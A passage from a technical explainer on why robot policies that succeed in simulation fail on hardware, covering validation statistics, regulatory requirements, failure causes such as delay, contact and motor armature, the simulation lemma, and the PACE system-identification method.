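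The correlations of 0.924 and 0.402 do not contradict each other, because they come from different policies, tasks and robots. A correlation depends on the policies and tasks used to measure it as well as on the simulator. An earlier paper, *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), reports a correlation of −0.475 between scores on a general simulated benchmark and real performance, so policies that did better in simulation tended to do worse on the robot. In simulations built to mirror the real tasks, the correlation was 0.895.

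A high correlation between simulated and real results for one skill may not carry over to another. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between its simulated picking tests and 752 real ones from RoboArena, a collection of real-robot evaluations. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive but much less certain, because there were fewer real attempts.

Users can also improve the match by briefly training policies on data from the simulator before testing them there. In the five-policy comparison, doing this with data from REALM raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.700 to 0.875 and halved the rank violation to 0.015. Some of a policy's failures in simulation come from unfamiliar graphics, and a little training removes them. With too much training, the policies start to repeat fixed movements, and the test no longer shows how they cope with change.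 Any such training also means that the team is testing an adapted copy of its policy.

Simulated and physical results are much harder to compare when the test conditions differ. In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026) had Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, search a university floor for objects such as a fridge or a laptop. Spot succeeded in 30 of 66 trials, or 45.5%, compared with 53.9% over 2,000 simulated searches. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of moving from simulation to hardware, because the simulated searches took place in other buildings, with household rooms and fewer kinds of object, and the researchers had changed the perception software to make it run on the robot. With only 66 trials, the real success rate could lie anywhere from about 34% to 57%, so chance alone could explain the gap.

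The individual failures are more informative than the two averages. The operator twice had to stop Spot as it tried to walk through a glass wall, and in five trials it entered an off-limits area. The researchers calculate that the success rate would be 50.8% without these seven trials. The lower figure, which includes them, is the better estimate of how the system performs in that building, because a comparison with reality should reveal differences such as undetected glass.

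### The same verdict

For a release decision, engineers need to know how often the simulated and physical verdicts agree on individual scenarios. Suppose a team simulates 1,000 scenarios, and 50 fail. It stages all 50 on a track, where 25 fail. It also stages 40 of the 950 simulated passes, chosen at random, and 1 fails. If that rate holds for all 950, about 24 of them would fail on the track.

| | Fails on the track | Passes on the track | Total |
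|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Passes in simulation | about 24 | about 926 | 950 |
| Total | about 49 | about 951 | 1,000 |

Half of the simulator's alarms are false, and it misses about 24 of some 49 real failures. Yet it agrees with the track on 25 failures and 926 passes, which is 951 scenarios, or 95%. A simulator that passed every scenario would agree with the track just as often while catching no failures. When failures are rare, overall agreement is almost useless for judging a simulator, so engineers have to report false alarms and false confidence (missed failures) separately.

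The number of missed failures is also very uncertain. One failure in 40 runs is compatible with a true rate between about 0.06% and 13%, or between 1 and 125 missed failures among the 950. A team that staged only the 50 simulated failures would have no estimate of this number.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested how well simulated results predict physical ones in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They scanned part of a test track in California into a simulator and wrote a scenario in the language Scenic. In the scenario, a car running Baidu's Apollo software turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates, and walks on. The runs varied in when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. A run was unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres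 of each other, and the car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre.

Of 1,294 simulated cases, about 2% were unsafe. The researchers repeated seven of the cases on a track, driving a real car towards a dummy on a motorised platform. In simulation, two of the seven had been unsafe, three had been safe but close to unsafe ones, and two had been clearly safe.

| Verdict in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
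|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

In one of the five unsafe runs, the car braked, crept forward while the dummy hesitated, and hit it. The simulator was clearly useful for finding dangerous cases, since seven cases picked at random from a set in which 2% were unsafe would probably have included no unsafe ones.

The experiment provides much less evidence about missed failures. One of the 15 physical runs of cases that had passed in simulation was unsafe, but that rate cannot be applied to all the simulated passes, because the researchers chose the failing case for its closeness to the unsafe ones. Applying it would give about 85 missed failures, far more than the simulator had caught. The calculation is valid only for randomly selected cases, as in the invented example.

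Repeated runs of the same case on the track could give different results. In four runs of one unsafe case, the smallest distance between the car and the dummy was 2.06, 2.24, 4.02 and 6.19 metres, so two runs were unsafe and two were safe. Part of the variation came from the equipment, because the platform could not start by itself at the right moment and someone had to start it by hand when a countdown ended. Engineers therefore have to compare failure rates rather than single runs, as they do with flaky simulated tests.

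The researchers also compared real and simulated paths by feeding the actual timings from four track runs into the simulator and simulating each run five times. The largest deviation between the real and simulated paths, in metres or seconds, was 5 to 11, compared with 1 to 4 between repeated simulations. They concluded that the simulator reproduced the car's general behaviour but was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

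Recordings from the car suggested causes for the six unsafe runs. In four, the planning software switched between yielding and driving on. In another, the software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second, and in the last it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The experiment covers one manoeuvre and software from 2019, so its percentages do not describe today's systems. But few published experiments follow simulated results with repeated track runs, partly because of the labour involved. Here, eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half day for about 25 runs.

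### From test results to risk on the road

To estimate how often the machine will fail in use, a team still has to weight each kind of situation by its exposure, meaning how common it is on the road, as in the earlier example of close cut-ins. The general formula is

failure rate on the road = Σ (share of real driving × failure rate in tests)

with one term for each kind of situation. Suppose that half of the 1,000 invented scenarios are close cut-ins, which account for 45 of the 49 real failures, and the other half are ordinary traffic, with the remaining 4. The unweighted failure rate is 4.9%. If close cut-ins make up 1% of such situations on the road, the weighted rate is

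0.01 × 45/500 + 0.99 × 4/500 = 0.09% + 0.79% ≈ 0.9%

Nearly nine-tenths of this estimate comes from the four failures in ordinary traffic. The cut-ins, where the team found most of its faults, hardly affect it. If one more ordinary scenario had failed, the estimate would have risen to about 1.1%. Tests that are good at finding faults can therefore be poor at measuring risk, which requires many runs in ordinary conditions.

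Simulation can also sharpen an estimate from a few physical tests. Suppose a robot succeeds in 60% of 20 real trials. In simulation, it succeeds in 70% of the same 20 trials and in 80% of 1,000 trials drawn from the full range of conditions. The 20 trials were therefore about 10 points harder than average, so the corrected estimate of real success is 70%. Statisticians call this method control variates, and Lambertenghi and colleagues describe a version of it for simulated tests called Sim2Val. The method works less well when simulated and real results are less correlated from trial to trial, and the correction is then smaller.

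The latest software has often had no failures, but its failure rate may still be above zero. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 runs without a failure, a team can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

The bound applies only to that mix of scenarios in that simulator. If the simulator shows only half of the real failures, as in the invented example, the bound on the real rate is about 1 in 500. If nobody has measured how many failures it misses, 3,000 clean runs put no limit on the real rate. The runs also have to be independent, so 3 scenarios repeated 1,000 times do not count as 3,000 independent runs. Engineers who fix every failure and rerun the same scenarios until all pass need a fresh sample before they can use the formula. These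 conditions help explain why practitioners at nine companies had no generally accepted way to decide when they had tested enough.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic to road deaths. The American rate was then about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million kilometres) without a single death. Simulated miles cannot simply replace real ones in the calculation, because the formula does not account for the reality gap.

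### What 235 studies measured

Research on driverless cars has focused more on reducing the reality gap than on measuring how it affects test verdicts. Lambertenghi and colleagues started from 4,195 publications and found 235 studies that measure or reduce the gap in testing. Of these, 179 (76%) try to reduce it, and the other 56 only measure it.

The measurements fall into four families: what the sensors record, how the driving software behaves, how the vehicle moves, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies report measurements from at least two families, nine from at least three, and three from all four. Safety outcomes appear in 34 studies, and just eight report how often tests passed or failed or how often a human had to take over.

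An improvement in one family may not carry over to the next. More realistic camera images may not change how the car brakes, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure if the car only just stops in time. To show that a better image makes the test result more reliable, a study has to trace the image's effect on the software's decision, the car's movement and the outcome. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine how many studies do this, and even a study with several kinds of measurement may not connect them.

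The comparison data are also limited. In 55 studies, researchers checked their method against a reference in which the road, the sensors and the vehicle's control were all real. Five of these studies used only recordings, which cannot respond to what the car does. Also, 188 studies (80%) released no code or data.

The survey covers only peer-reviewed work in English since 2018, so it omits company measurements not published in journals or at conferences. It recommends shared collections of paired simulated and physical runs, with the full table of passes and failures and a separate count for scenarios near the limit, where small errors matter most.

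### What regulators ask before virtual tests count

Regulators accept simulated evidence if the manufacturer can justify its simulator. European Union Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the approval rules for fully automated vehicles, requires a credibility assessment of the models and software, together called the virtual toolchain. The assessment covers what they can do, how accurately they reproduce measured data, whether the code and data are sound, what training their users need, and whether they suit the purpose. The manufacturer has to document how it checked the code, how it compared the models with physical tests, and how uncertain the results are.

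According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, UN guidelines for assessing automated driving recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and ask manufacturers to justify any conclusion that goes beyond the scenarios they compared. Euro NCAP, which publishes crash-safety ratings, also checks simulated results against physical tests, but its procedure allows the simulated car to perceive its surroundings perfectly. A good simulated result is therefore evidence about braking and steering, but little evidence that the cameras would detect a pedestrian.

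The UN rules of June 2026 on automated driving were not yet in force in early December. One of their two forms is a regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) received the text on 28 July and then sent it to those countries as draft Regulation No. 185. It counts as adopted unless enough of them object within six months of the notice, so the objection period runs until at least late January 2027. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the effective date.

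The other is a global technical regulation, which also addresses countries outside that system, such as the United States and China. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), it requires simulation, physical tests, monitoring, a safety management system and a documented argument that the vehicle can safely handle the entire driving task. A guidance document that explains both texts was still a draft in May and adds no new obligations (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

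## Why does a machine that works in simulation fail on hardware?

Comparing simulated and physical results shows how much a machine's behaviour differs between the two, but not why. Aljalbout and colleagues sort the causes into dynamics, perception, actuation and system design. An engineer diagnosing a failed run needs narrower categories, because a misplaced centre of mass and a foot that lands late both count as dynamics but need different fixes.

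| Cause | What differs from the simulation | Typical sign on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Body dynamics | How much the parts weigh and where the weight sits | The machine leans, overshoots or undershoots |
| Contact and terrain | When surfaces touch, and how they give and grip | Feet kick or slip; objects slide out of a grasp |
| Sensing and state estimation | Readings are noisy, late, frozen or missing | The run starts well, then goes astray |
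| Timing | Commands take effect later | Motors shake, or swings grow |
| Situations never simulated | The machine meets conditions missing from its training | One kind of task fails every time |
| Success test | The test accepts behaviour that nobody wanted | Strange movements that scored well |
| Software | Settings, filters or safety limits exist on only one side | Trembling or sluggish motion from the start |

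Motors and joints add causes of their own, and several causes usually act at once.

### Weight, contact and timing in one legged robot

In *Whole-Body Inverse Dynamics MPC for Legged Loco-Manipulation*, Molnar, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared simulation and hardware for the Unitree B2, a four-legged robot of about 70 kilograms carrying an arm. Their controller uses model predictive control, in which a computer calculates the joint torques that would best move the robot over the next 0.56 seconds, the robot carries out the start of that plan, and the computer plans again from new measurements. This cycle ran 80 times a second, leaving 12.5 milliseconds for each plan. The real robot walked while pulling a 10-kilogram load, but only after the researchers had made several corrections.

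One correction was to the centre of mass of the robot's body, which the model placed within 1 centimetre of the geometric centre. On the real robot, the researchers measured a rearward weight shift of about 60%, which probably means that the hind legs carried about 60% of the weight. If the front and hind feet stand 70 centimetres apart, the centre of mass is then 7 centimetres behind the middle. Gravity adds a tipping torque of about 48 newton-metres that the plan leaves out, so the robot leans backwards. The lean shrank considerably when the researchers entered the measured offset in the model and adjusted the planned foot forces.

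**Contact** also differed. The B2 has no sensors that detect when a foot touches the ground, so the state estimator relied on the planned step schedule. In simulation, the torque at the rear left calf joint rose at touchdown and the joint's speed stayed steady. On hardware, the speed spiked, a sign that the foot had landed late. The motor was already pushing hard enough to carry the robot's weight while the foot was still in the air, and the controller then reduced the torque until the foot made contact. Small differences in height are enough to cause this. If the floor is 1 centimetre lower than planned, a foot moving down at half a metre per second lands 20 milliseconds late, which is longer than a whole planning cycle.

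The third difference was timing. Each plan took 12.5 milliseconds on average in simulation but occasionally up to 20 on hardware, although the same desktop processor did the calculation. When a plan is late, the robot continues with the previous one, and the new plan starts from measurements that are out of date. The researchers suspect that the delay itself, or errors in the model, moved the real robot away from the predicted state, which slowed the calculation. If so, one late plan can make later plans late too.

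The researchers stabilised the robot by damping its joints. In a simulation that ignored computing time, the robot walked without any damping. With computing time included, it needed a damping gain of about 5 to keep the motors from oscillating, and on hardware it needed about 20. The increase from 0 to 5 is due to the computing delay alone. The increase from 5 to 20 combines the effects of all other differences, including late contact, noisy joint readings, and the motor friction and rotor inertia missing from the model. The study does not show how much each of these contributed, and it compares simulated and real signals in detail for only one joint.

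Some simulated tests leave out computing time by pausing the simulator while the AI model computes. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, describes a simulated copy of a low-cost robot arm and notes that this practice is common in tests of AI agents, including his own. Five systems ranked in the same order in simulation as on the real arm, but the simulation overestimated each one's success rate by 9 to 31 percentage points. The experiment does not show how much of this gap was due to timing.

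### Sensing, unfamiliar situations, wrong goals and mismatched software

**Sensing.** A simulated camera normally delivers a fresh image at every step. On a real robot, a fault in the sensor or its connection can leave the controller receiving the same old image repeatedly. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two vision-language-action policies on simulated robot-arm tasks. Each policy used a camera that showed the whole scene and another on the arm's wrist, and the researchers blacked out or froze one of the two cameras.

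The policies succeeded in 12 to 13% of attempts when the wrist camera's image was black, and in at most 4% when it was frozen. The frozen image also made the arm move more violently. In one set of tests, a joint exceeded its speed limit in 82% of runs with a frozen image and in 3.3% with a black one. For the first second, the commands hardly differed from those of a policy with working cameras, but after 2.5 seconds their directions no longer had any clear relation to the normal ones.

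The researchers repeated the test on a real arm, with ten attempts per condition. The arm succeeded ten times with working cameras, five times with the scene camera frozen, and never with the wrist camera frozen or black. The extreme joint positions seen in simulation did not recur consistently. A state estimator that accumulates errors causes a similar problem, because a drifting estimate can look as plausible as a correct one.

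A machine can fail on hardware when it meets a situation that was never simulated. Training adjusts a policy only for the conditions it meets, so its commands may not be sensible in others. Engineers can add a missing situation if they can describe it, but the failure may prevent them from collecting the data they need. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a simulator until its data match recordings from the robot. Digit, a humanoid robot from Agility Robotics, could walk backwards in simulation but fell backwards on hardware, so the recordings contained no valid backward walking. The method found no settings that reproduced the fall, and adding the failed runs to the data did not help. The researchers warn that retraining in a wrongly adjusted simulator misleads the policy.

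**A success test can reward the wrong behaviour.** Training by trial and error favours any behaviour that passes the test, intended or not. In one RoboTwin task, a robot arm has to lift a can and put it down beside a pot. The test checks only whether the can ends up beside the pot, so the arm can also pass by shoving the pot towards the can. *Prism-GRPO* (Deng, Lu et al., 2026) compared three training methods on this task. With one of them, up to 20% of the simulated successes were shoves, depending on the random seed. With the paper's own method, which also rewards gentle contact, the share stayed below 1.5%.

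The shove worked in simulation partly because the pot slid too far when the arm struck it. On a real arm, the same blow moved the pot much less, so the errors in the goal and the contact physics compounded each other. In 25 real trials per method, the policy most prone to shoving shoved the pot five times and placed the can properly twice. The gentler policy never shoved the pot and placed the can properly six times. With so few trials, the difference in proper placements could be due to chance.

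A machine can behave differently on hardware because the software around its policy differs from the simulation, even if the policy itself is identical. Aljalbout and colleagues list mismatched control rates, missing filters, and safety mechanisms such as virtual walls, which developers often add only on the real machine. For the B2 hardware, Molnar and colleagues added a filter for noisy joint speeds, which also delays the signal slightly. The settings delivered with the policy can also be faulty. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026) describes a humanoid that trembled and fell because of a corrupted deployment file.

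### How feedback makes a small error grow

Feedback usually corrects small errors, but late feedback can amplify them. Suppose a balancing robot leans by x degrees, and that without control the lean grows by 10% at each step. The controller subtracts 0.8 times the lean it measured d steps earlier:

x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) − 0.8 x(t−d)

With no delay, this becomes x(t+1) = 0.3 x(t), so each step leaves 30% of the error. With a delay, the long-term behaviour follows from the solutions of the form x(t) = zᵗ, which satisfy

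z^(d+1) − 1.1 z^d + 0.8 = 0

The error dies out if every solution z has a magnitude below 1. For one step of delay, the equation is z² − 1.1z + 0.8 = 0, and both solutions have magnitude √0.8 ≈ 0.89. For two steps, it is z³ − 1.1z² + 0.8 = 0, and the largest magnitude is 1.09, so the error grows. The table is for 50 commands a second and a robot that was upright before it suddenly leaned by 1 degree.

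| Delay | Factor per step | What happens to the 1-degree lean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | Falls to 0.03 degrees after 3 steps |
| 1 step (20 ms) | 0.89 | Swings to 0.8 degrees the other way after 4 steps, then dies out |
| 2 steps (40 ms) | 1.09 | Swings to 1.8 degrees the other way after 6 steps and back to 2.9 degrees after 11 |

With 40 milliseconds of delay, the correction for a forward lean is still acting when the robot is already falling backwards, so it pushes the robot further over. The swings double every 0.16 seconds, growing by about 9% a step, compared with 10% without any controller.

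A gentler correction avoids this. If the controller subtracts 0.3 times the measured lean instead of 0.8, the error shrinks to about 0.8 of its previous size at each step, with or without a two-step delay. In a simulator without delay, the stronger controller looks much better, and training that rewards fast recovery would select it. But only the gentler controller keeps a robot with 40 milliseconds of delay upright.

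Other modelling errors do less damage here. If the real robot's lean grew by 20% a step instead of 10%, the strong controller without delay would still reduce it to 0.4 of its previous size at each step. An engineer therefore cannot judge a simulator error by its size alone, because its effect also depends on whether feedback can correct it in time. A frozen camera is an extreme case of delay, since its image becomes one step older at every step.

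This equation does not predict when a particular robot will fall, because real machines have motor limits and many joints that affect one another. It does show why a controller can need damping once a simulator includes computing time, as the B2's controller did.

### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a policy earns a reward at each step. Its theory includes a general limit on how much a simulator's errors can matter, known as the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps in the future counts only γᵗ as much as an immediate one, where γ is the discount factor. If V is a policy's expected total reward on the real machine and V̂ its total in simulation, the lemma, as Lobel and Parr (2024) state it in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*,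 is

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

Here ε_R is the largest error in the simulated rewards. ε_T is the largest error in the simulator's next-state probabilities, measured as the sum of the absolute differences over all possible next states. If the simulator sends the machine to a wrong state 1% of the time, ε_T is 0.02, because 1% is missing from the right states and 1% is added to the wrong ones.

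With a discount of 0.99, the highest possible total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100. A 1% error in the probabilities, with correct rewards, gives

0.99 × 0.02 ÷ (2 × 0.01²) = 99

The lemma then guarantees only that the simulated and real totals differ by at most 99 points out of 100, which is almost no guarantee. A 1% error in the rewards alone would add 1 point to this bound. The probability error adds far more because the lemma divides it by (1 − γ)², so its effect grows with the square of the number of steps that count.

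Part of the problem is the lemma itself. It adds a fresh 1% error at every step, so after 100 steps the errors add up to the whole probability. In fact, at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the simulated probability still agrees with the real one at that point. Lobel and Parr used this to derive the tightest possible bound:

|V − V̂| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

For the same 1% error, the bound is about 50 points instead of 99, and a constructed case reaches it exactly. In a robot version of that case, the simulated robot never falls and earns 1 at every step, for a total of 100. The real robot has a 1% chance of falling at each step and never gets up, so its expected total is about 50.

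The guarantee is weaker for training, because the policy that is best in the simulator can fall short of the best policy for the real machine by up to twice the bound. That is about 99.5 points here, so even the tightest bound rules out almost nothing.

A 1% error will not necessarily ruin a controller, because the bound describes the worst case, in which every wrong step leads somewhere the machine cannot recover from. Feedback normally corrects most deviations, and the real loss may be close to zero. The lemma also uses the simulator's largest error in any state, even one the machine never enters. It compares probabilities rather than distances, so if a simulator without randomness always puts a foot 1 millimetre from where it really lands, ε_T has its maximum value of 2, just as if the foot were a metre off. The bound can therefore be too loose to be useful even for an excellent robot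 simulator.

A small error per step is therefore not enough to show that a policy will work on hardware. Engineers also have to know which states the policy visits and whether it can recover there. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version of the lemma that reflects this by using the average model error on the collected data instead of the largest error, and by adding a term for how much the tested policy differs from the one that collected the data. This fits the ANYmal audit, in which the failed policies had moved far outside the recordings.

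### A drone that fails at the second gap

In *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation to fly a drone through narrow, tilted gaps, then ran it on the real drone without retraining. The drone is 38 centimetres wide and 10 high, and the rectangular gap measures 60 by 20 centimetres, which leaves 5 centimetres above and below. The policy receives camera images that show only the outline of the gap, along with the drone's roll and pitch, 60 times a second. It gets no measurement of position or speed, so it has to infer them from the sequence of images, using a neural network with an internal memory.

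With a single physical gap, the drone succeeded in 29 of 30 flights when the gap was rolled by up to 60 degrees, and in 27 of 30 when it was rolled further. Two or three gaps in a row were harder. On a track with three gaps offset sideways, the real drone failed at the second or third gap in some flights that worked in simulation. This test used images computed from the drone's measured position instead of physical gaps, so there were no frames to hit. After the first gap, the real drone's motion showed no significant difference from the simulated one.

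One possible explanation is that small deviations add up while the room to correct them shrinks. On another track, the gaps are only 0.8 metres apart. At 4 metres per second, the drone covers this distance in 0.2 seconds, during which its camera takes 12 images. The way it leaves one gap restricts how it can enter the next.

Whether a drone gets through a gap can depend on how much time it has to correct its path. In simulation, the researchers tested a policy that had trained only with stationary gaps. They moved a gap sideways at 1 metre per second and stopped it abruptly as the drone approached. When the gap stopped 2 metres away, the drone had time to adjust and passed through. It also passed through when the gap stopped half a metre away, because it was still lined up. When the gap stopped 1 metre away, the drone collided because it was far enough away to drift out of line but too close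 to recover.

Another explanation is that the policy's memory differed even though the drone's motion did not. The memory depends on all the earlier images, and real images never exactly match simulated ones. The balancing equation also depends on the past. With two steps of delay, a robot that is exactly upright now but leaned by 1 degree two steps ago will lean by 0.8 degrees the other way at the next step.

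Simple delay is a less likely explanation. The drone takes about 20 milliseconds to respond to a command to rotate, but the simulator included this delay, and also varying it during training barely changed the results with single gaps. Speed probably plays a part, because faster flight leaves fewer images per metre and less time to correct errors. In simulation, the camera-based policy fell further behind one with exact position and speed data as the speed limit rose. The real drone also did worse at higher speeds.

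The accumulated deviations, the diverging memory and the reduced room for error are the researchers' hypotheses, and their experiments do not distinguish between them. An engineer who compared only the drone's position, speed and tilt after the first gap would have found nothing wrong.

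## How do real motors and joints differ from simulated ones?

The simplest simulators treat a motor as an ideal torque source that delivers the commanded torque instantly, regardless of joint speed or battery charge. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) identify the effects this leaves out as a primary reason policies that look stable in simulation fail on hardware. Real motors deliver torque late, produce less of it at high speed, and use part of it to turn their own rotors and gears.

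### The joint equation

With an ideal torque source, a joint obeys Newton's law in its simplest form, I_link a = τ. Here τ is the motor's torque, I_link the inertia of the part that the joint moves, and a the joint's acceleration. Real joints follow something closer to

(I_link + I_arm) a = τ − d v − τ_dry sign(v) + τ_load

where v is the joint's speed and τ_load is the torque from outside, for example from gravity or the ground. I_arm is the armature, the inertia of the motor's spinning rotor as it counts at the joint after gearing. The viscous friction d v grows with speed, like the drag on a spoon in honey. The dry friction τ_dry has a constant size and always opposes the motion, so sign(v) is +1 or −1 depending on the direction.

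Learned policies for legged robots usually send each joint a target angle, often 50 times a second. A position-control law turns the target into torque at a much higher rate:

τ = Kp (q_target(t − T) − q) − Kd v, with |τ| ≤ τ_max(v)

Here q is the measured angle, q_target the target angle, t the time and T the command delay. The gain Kp acts like a spring and Kd like a damper. τ_max is the largest torque the motor can produce at speed v. The law has no integral term, so friction can leave a lasting error. With a Kp of 40 newton-metres per radian and a dry friction of 0.5 newton-metres, the joint can stay 0.7 degrees short of its target.

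The armature is often larger than people expect. With a gear ratio of N, the rotor turns N times as fast as the joint, and the gearbox also multiplies the torque needed to accelerate the rotor by N, so the armature is N² times the rotor's inertia. The humanoid in *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues, 2026) has a gear ratio of 501.9, which multiplies the inertia of each rotor by about 250,000.

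The torque limit depends on speed because a spinning motor also acts as a generator. Bao and colleagues give the standard equation for the current i:

L di/dt = V − R i − k ω

V is the supply voltage, R the resistance of the windings, L their inductance and ω the rotor's speed. The current determines the torque, and the inductance keeps the current from rising instantly. The term k ω is the voltage that the motor generates against the supply. If a 48-volt motor spins fast enough to generate 36 volts, only 12 volts remain to drive current, a quarter of what is available at standstill. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends a torque limit that varies with speed, because a policy trained with full standstill torque at every speed can learn motions that the motor cannot perform.

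A weak battery makes this worse. If its voltage sags from 48 to 42 volts, the fast motor in the example has 6 volts left instead of 12, so a one-eighth drop in supply voltage halves the available torque. The battery also limits the total current. In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) trained a running policy for the four-legged ANYmal that reached about 4 metres per second in simulation. The real robot peaked near 3 because its battery could supply at most 32 amperes. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025), researchers left the robot's power distribution limits out of the simulator, and the knee commands on hardware drifted from the simulated ones during a hard acceleration.

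Heat limits how long a motor can hold a large torque, because windings with resistance R carrying a current i produce R i² watts of heat. Based on the motor data that Bjelonic and colleagues list for Tytan, a 52-kilogram four-legged robot from ETH Zurich, a hip motor produces about 86 watts of heat when holding 30 newton-metres and about 340 watts when holding 60. Temperature and wear also shift a joint's friction, so a model that fits a cold robot may not fit the same robot an hour later.

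Gears also need a little play between their teeth, called backlash. When the motor reverses, it turns through this gap before the joint moves. In *Learning Whole-Body Control for a Salamander Robot* (2026), a robot simulated without backlash lifted its front feet higher than the real one did. In *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025), policies trained without backlash and joint springiness coped poorly with disturbances on the small humanoid BRUCE. With policies trained on both effects, the robot lifted its feet and stepped earlier after a push, although the researchers judged this by eye.

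Training by trial and error tends to find such omissions. In early experiments described in *The Open Ant* (2026), a policy moved a small legged robot forward in simulation by jerking its legs rapidly. The same motions did not move the real robot forward.

### A worked example

*Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of a four-legged robot's motors: an armature of 0.0162 kg m², a viscous friction of 0.0972 N m s/rad and a command delay of 3 milliseconds. Suppose such a motor moves a light lower leg with an invented inertia of 0.005 kg m² and invented gains of Kp = 40 and Kd = 1.

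Without dry friction and torque limits, the joint behaves like a weight on a damped spring. If I is the total inertia, its natural frequency f and damping ratio ζ are

f = √(Kp / I) / 2π
ζ = (Kd + d) / (2 √(Kp I))

If a joint's damping ratio ζ is below 1, the joint overshoots a new target by a fraction exp(−πζ / √(1 − ζ²)) of the distance to it. If ζ is 1 or more, the joint does not overshoot.

| | Simulator without armature | Joint with armature |
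|---|---|---|
| Total inertia | 0.005 kg m² | 0.0212 kg m² |
| Natural frequency | 14.2 Hz | 6.9 Hz |
| Damping ratio | 1.23 | 0.60 |
| Distance covered after 20 ms | 47% | 26% |
| Distance covered after 90 ms | 98% | 110% |

The rotor accounts for three-quarters of the inertia, so the simulator without armature leaves out most of what the motor has to accelerate. The simulated joint moves quickly and never overshoots, so an engineer who tuned the gains there would see no reason to add damping. The real joint has covered only a quarter of the distance when a policy running 50 times a second sends its next target, and it later overshoots by about 10%.

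Delay adds to the lag. If the target swings back and forth f times a second, a delay of T seconds makes the joint lag by a further 360 f T degrees of a cycle. At 6.9 swings a second, a 3-millisecond delay adds 7.5 degrees and a 20-millisecond delay adds 50. At that frequency, inertia and damping already make the real joint lag by 90 degrees, while the simulator without armature gives a lag of 57 degrees. Leaving out the armature therefore causes an error of 33 degrees, more than four times the error from leaving out a 3-millisecond delay. With a 20-millisecond delay, the real joint lags by 140 degrees, and at 180 it would move in the opposite direction to its target.

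These figures assume that only the target is delayed and that the position-control law uses fresh measurements. If the law runs on the robot's main computer and its torque commands arrive late, the delay is inside the feedback loop. In this example, a delay of more than about 18 milliseconds then makes the swings grow without limit, as with the delayed balancing robot in the previous section.

### PACE, step by step

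Engineers can calculate the armature if the manufacturer publishes the gear ratio and the rotor's inertia, but they usually have to measure friction and delay. Fitting a simulator's physical parameters to measurements is called system identification. Bjelonic and colleagues developed a system identification method called PACE (Precise Adaptation through Continuous Evolution), which needs only the encoders that most robots already have.

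The researchers first hang the robot up so that its legs swing freely and its body stays still. All joints then follow a chirp for 20 to 60 seconds, a back-and-forth motion that gradually speeds up from 0.1 swings a second to as many as 10. ANYmal's chirp stops at 2 because its suspended set-up could not take more. Opposite legs move symmetrically so that their forces on the body cancel out. The researchers record the target angles and the measured angles.

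Next, they replay the recorded targets in 4,096 simulations at once, each with different parameter values. Every joint has four parameters: armature, viscous friction, dry friction, and a constant offset in its angle reading. One command delay applies to the whole robot, so a robot with 12 joints has 4 × 12 + 1 = 49 parameters. Each simulation's score is the average squared difference between its joint angles and the real ones.

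An evolutionary search then improves the values. It takes the best-scoring simulations, draws 4,096 new sets of values around them, and repeats. As it goes, it adjusts the spread of the new values to take larger steps in directions that help. PACE evolves simulators to match a fixed recording, whereas evolutionary robotics in the 1990s evolved controllers in a fixed simulator. The search takes 10 to 24 hours on one graphics processor.

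Finally, the researchers train a walking policy in the fitted simulator and run it on the robot without retraining. They still vary the ground, its friction and random pushes during training, but unlike most developers, they do not randomise the robot's own dynamics.

### Why the legs hang free and the gains stay fixed

The legs have to hang free partly because the ground would push on them with forces that the encoders do not measure. Even perfect force measurements would not fully solve the problem, because when a foot is on the ground, the knee has to move the robot's body as well as the leg. For ANYmal, this raises the inertia at the joint by a factor of 10 to 100. If the armature made up one-fiftieth of the total, a 20% error in it would change the joint's acceleration by only 0.4%, which is too little to measure reliably.

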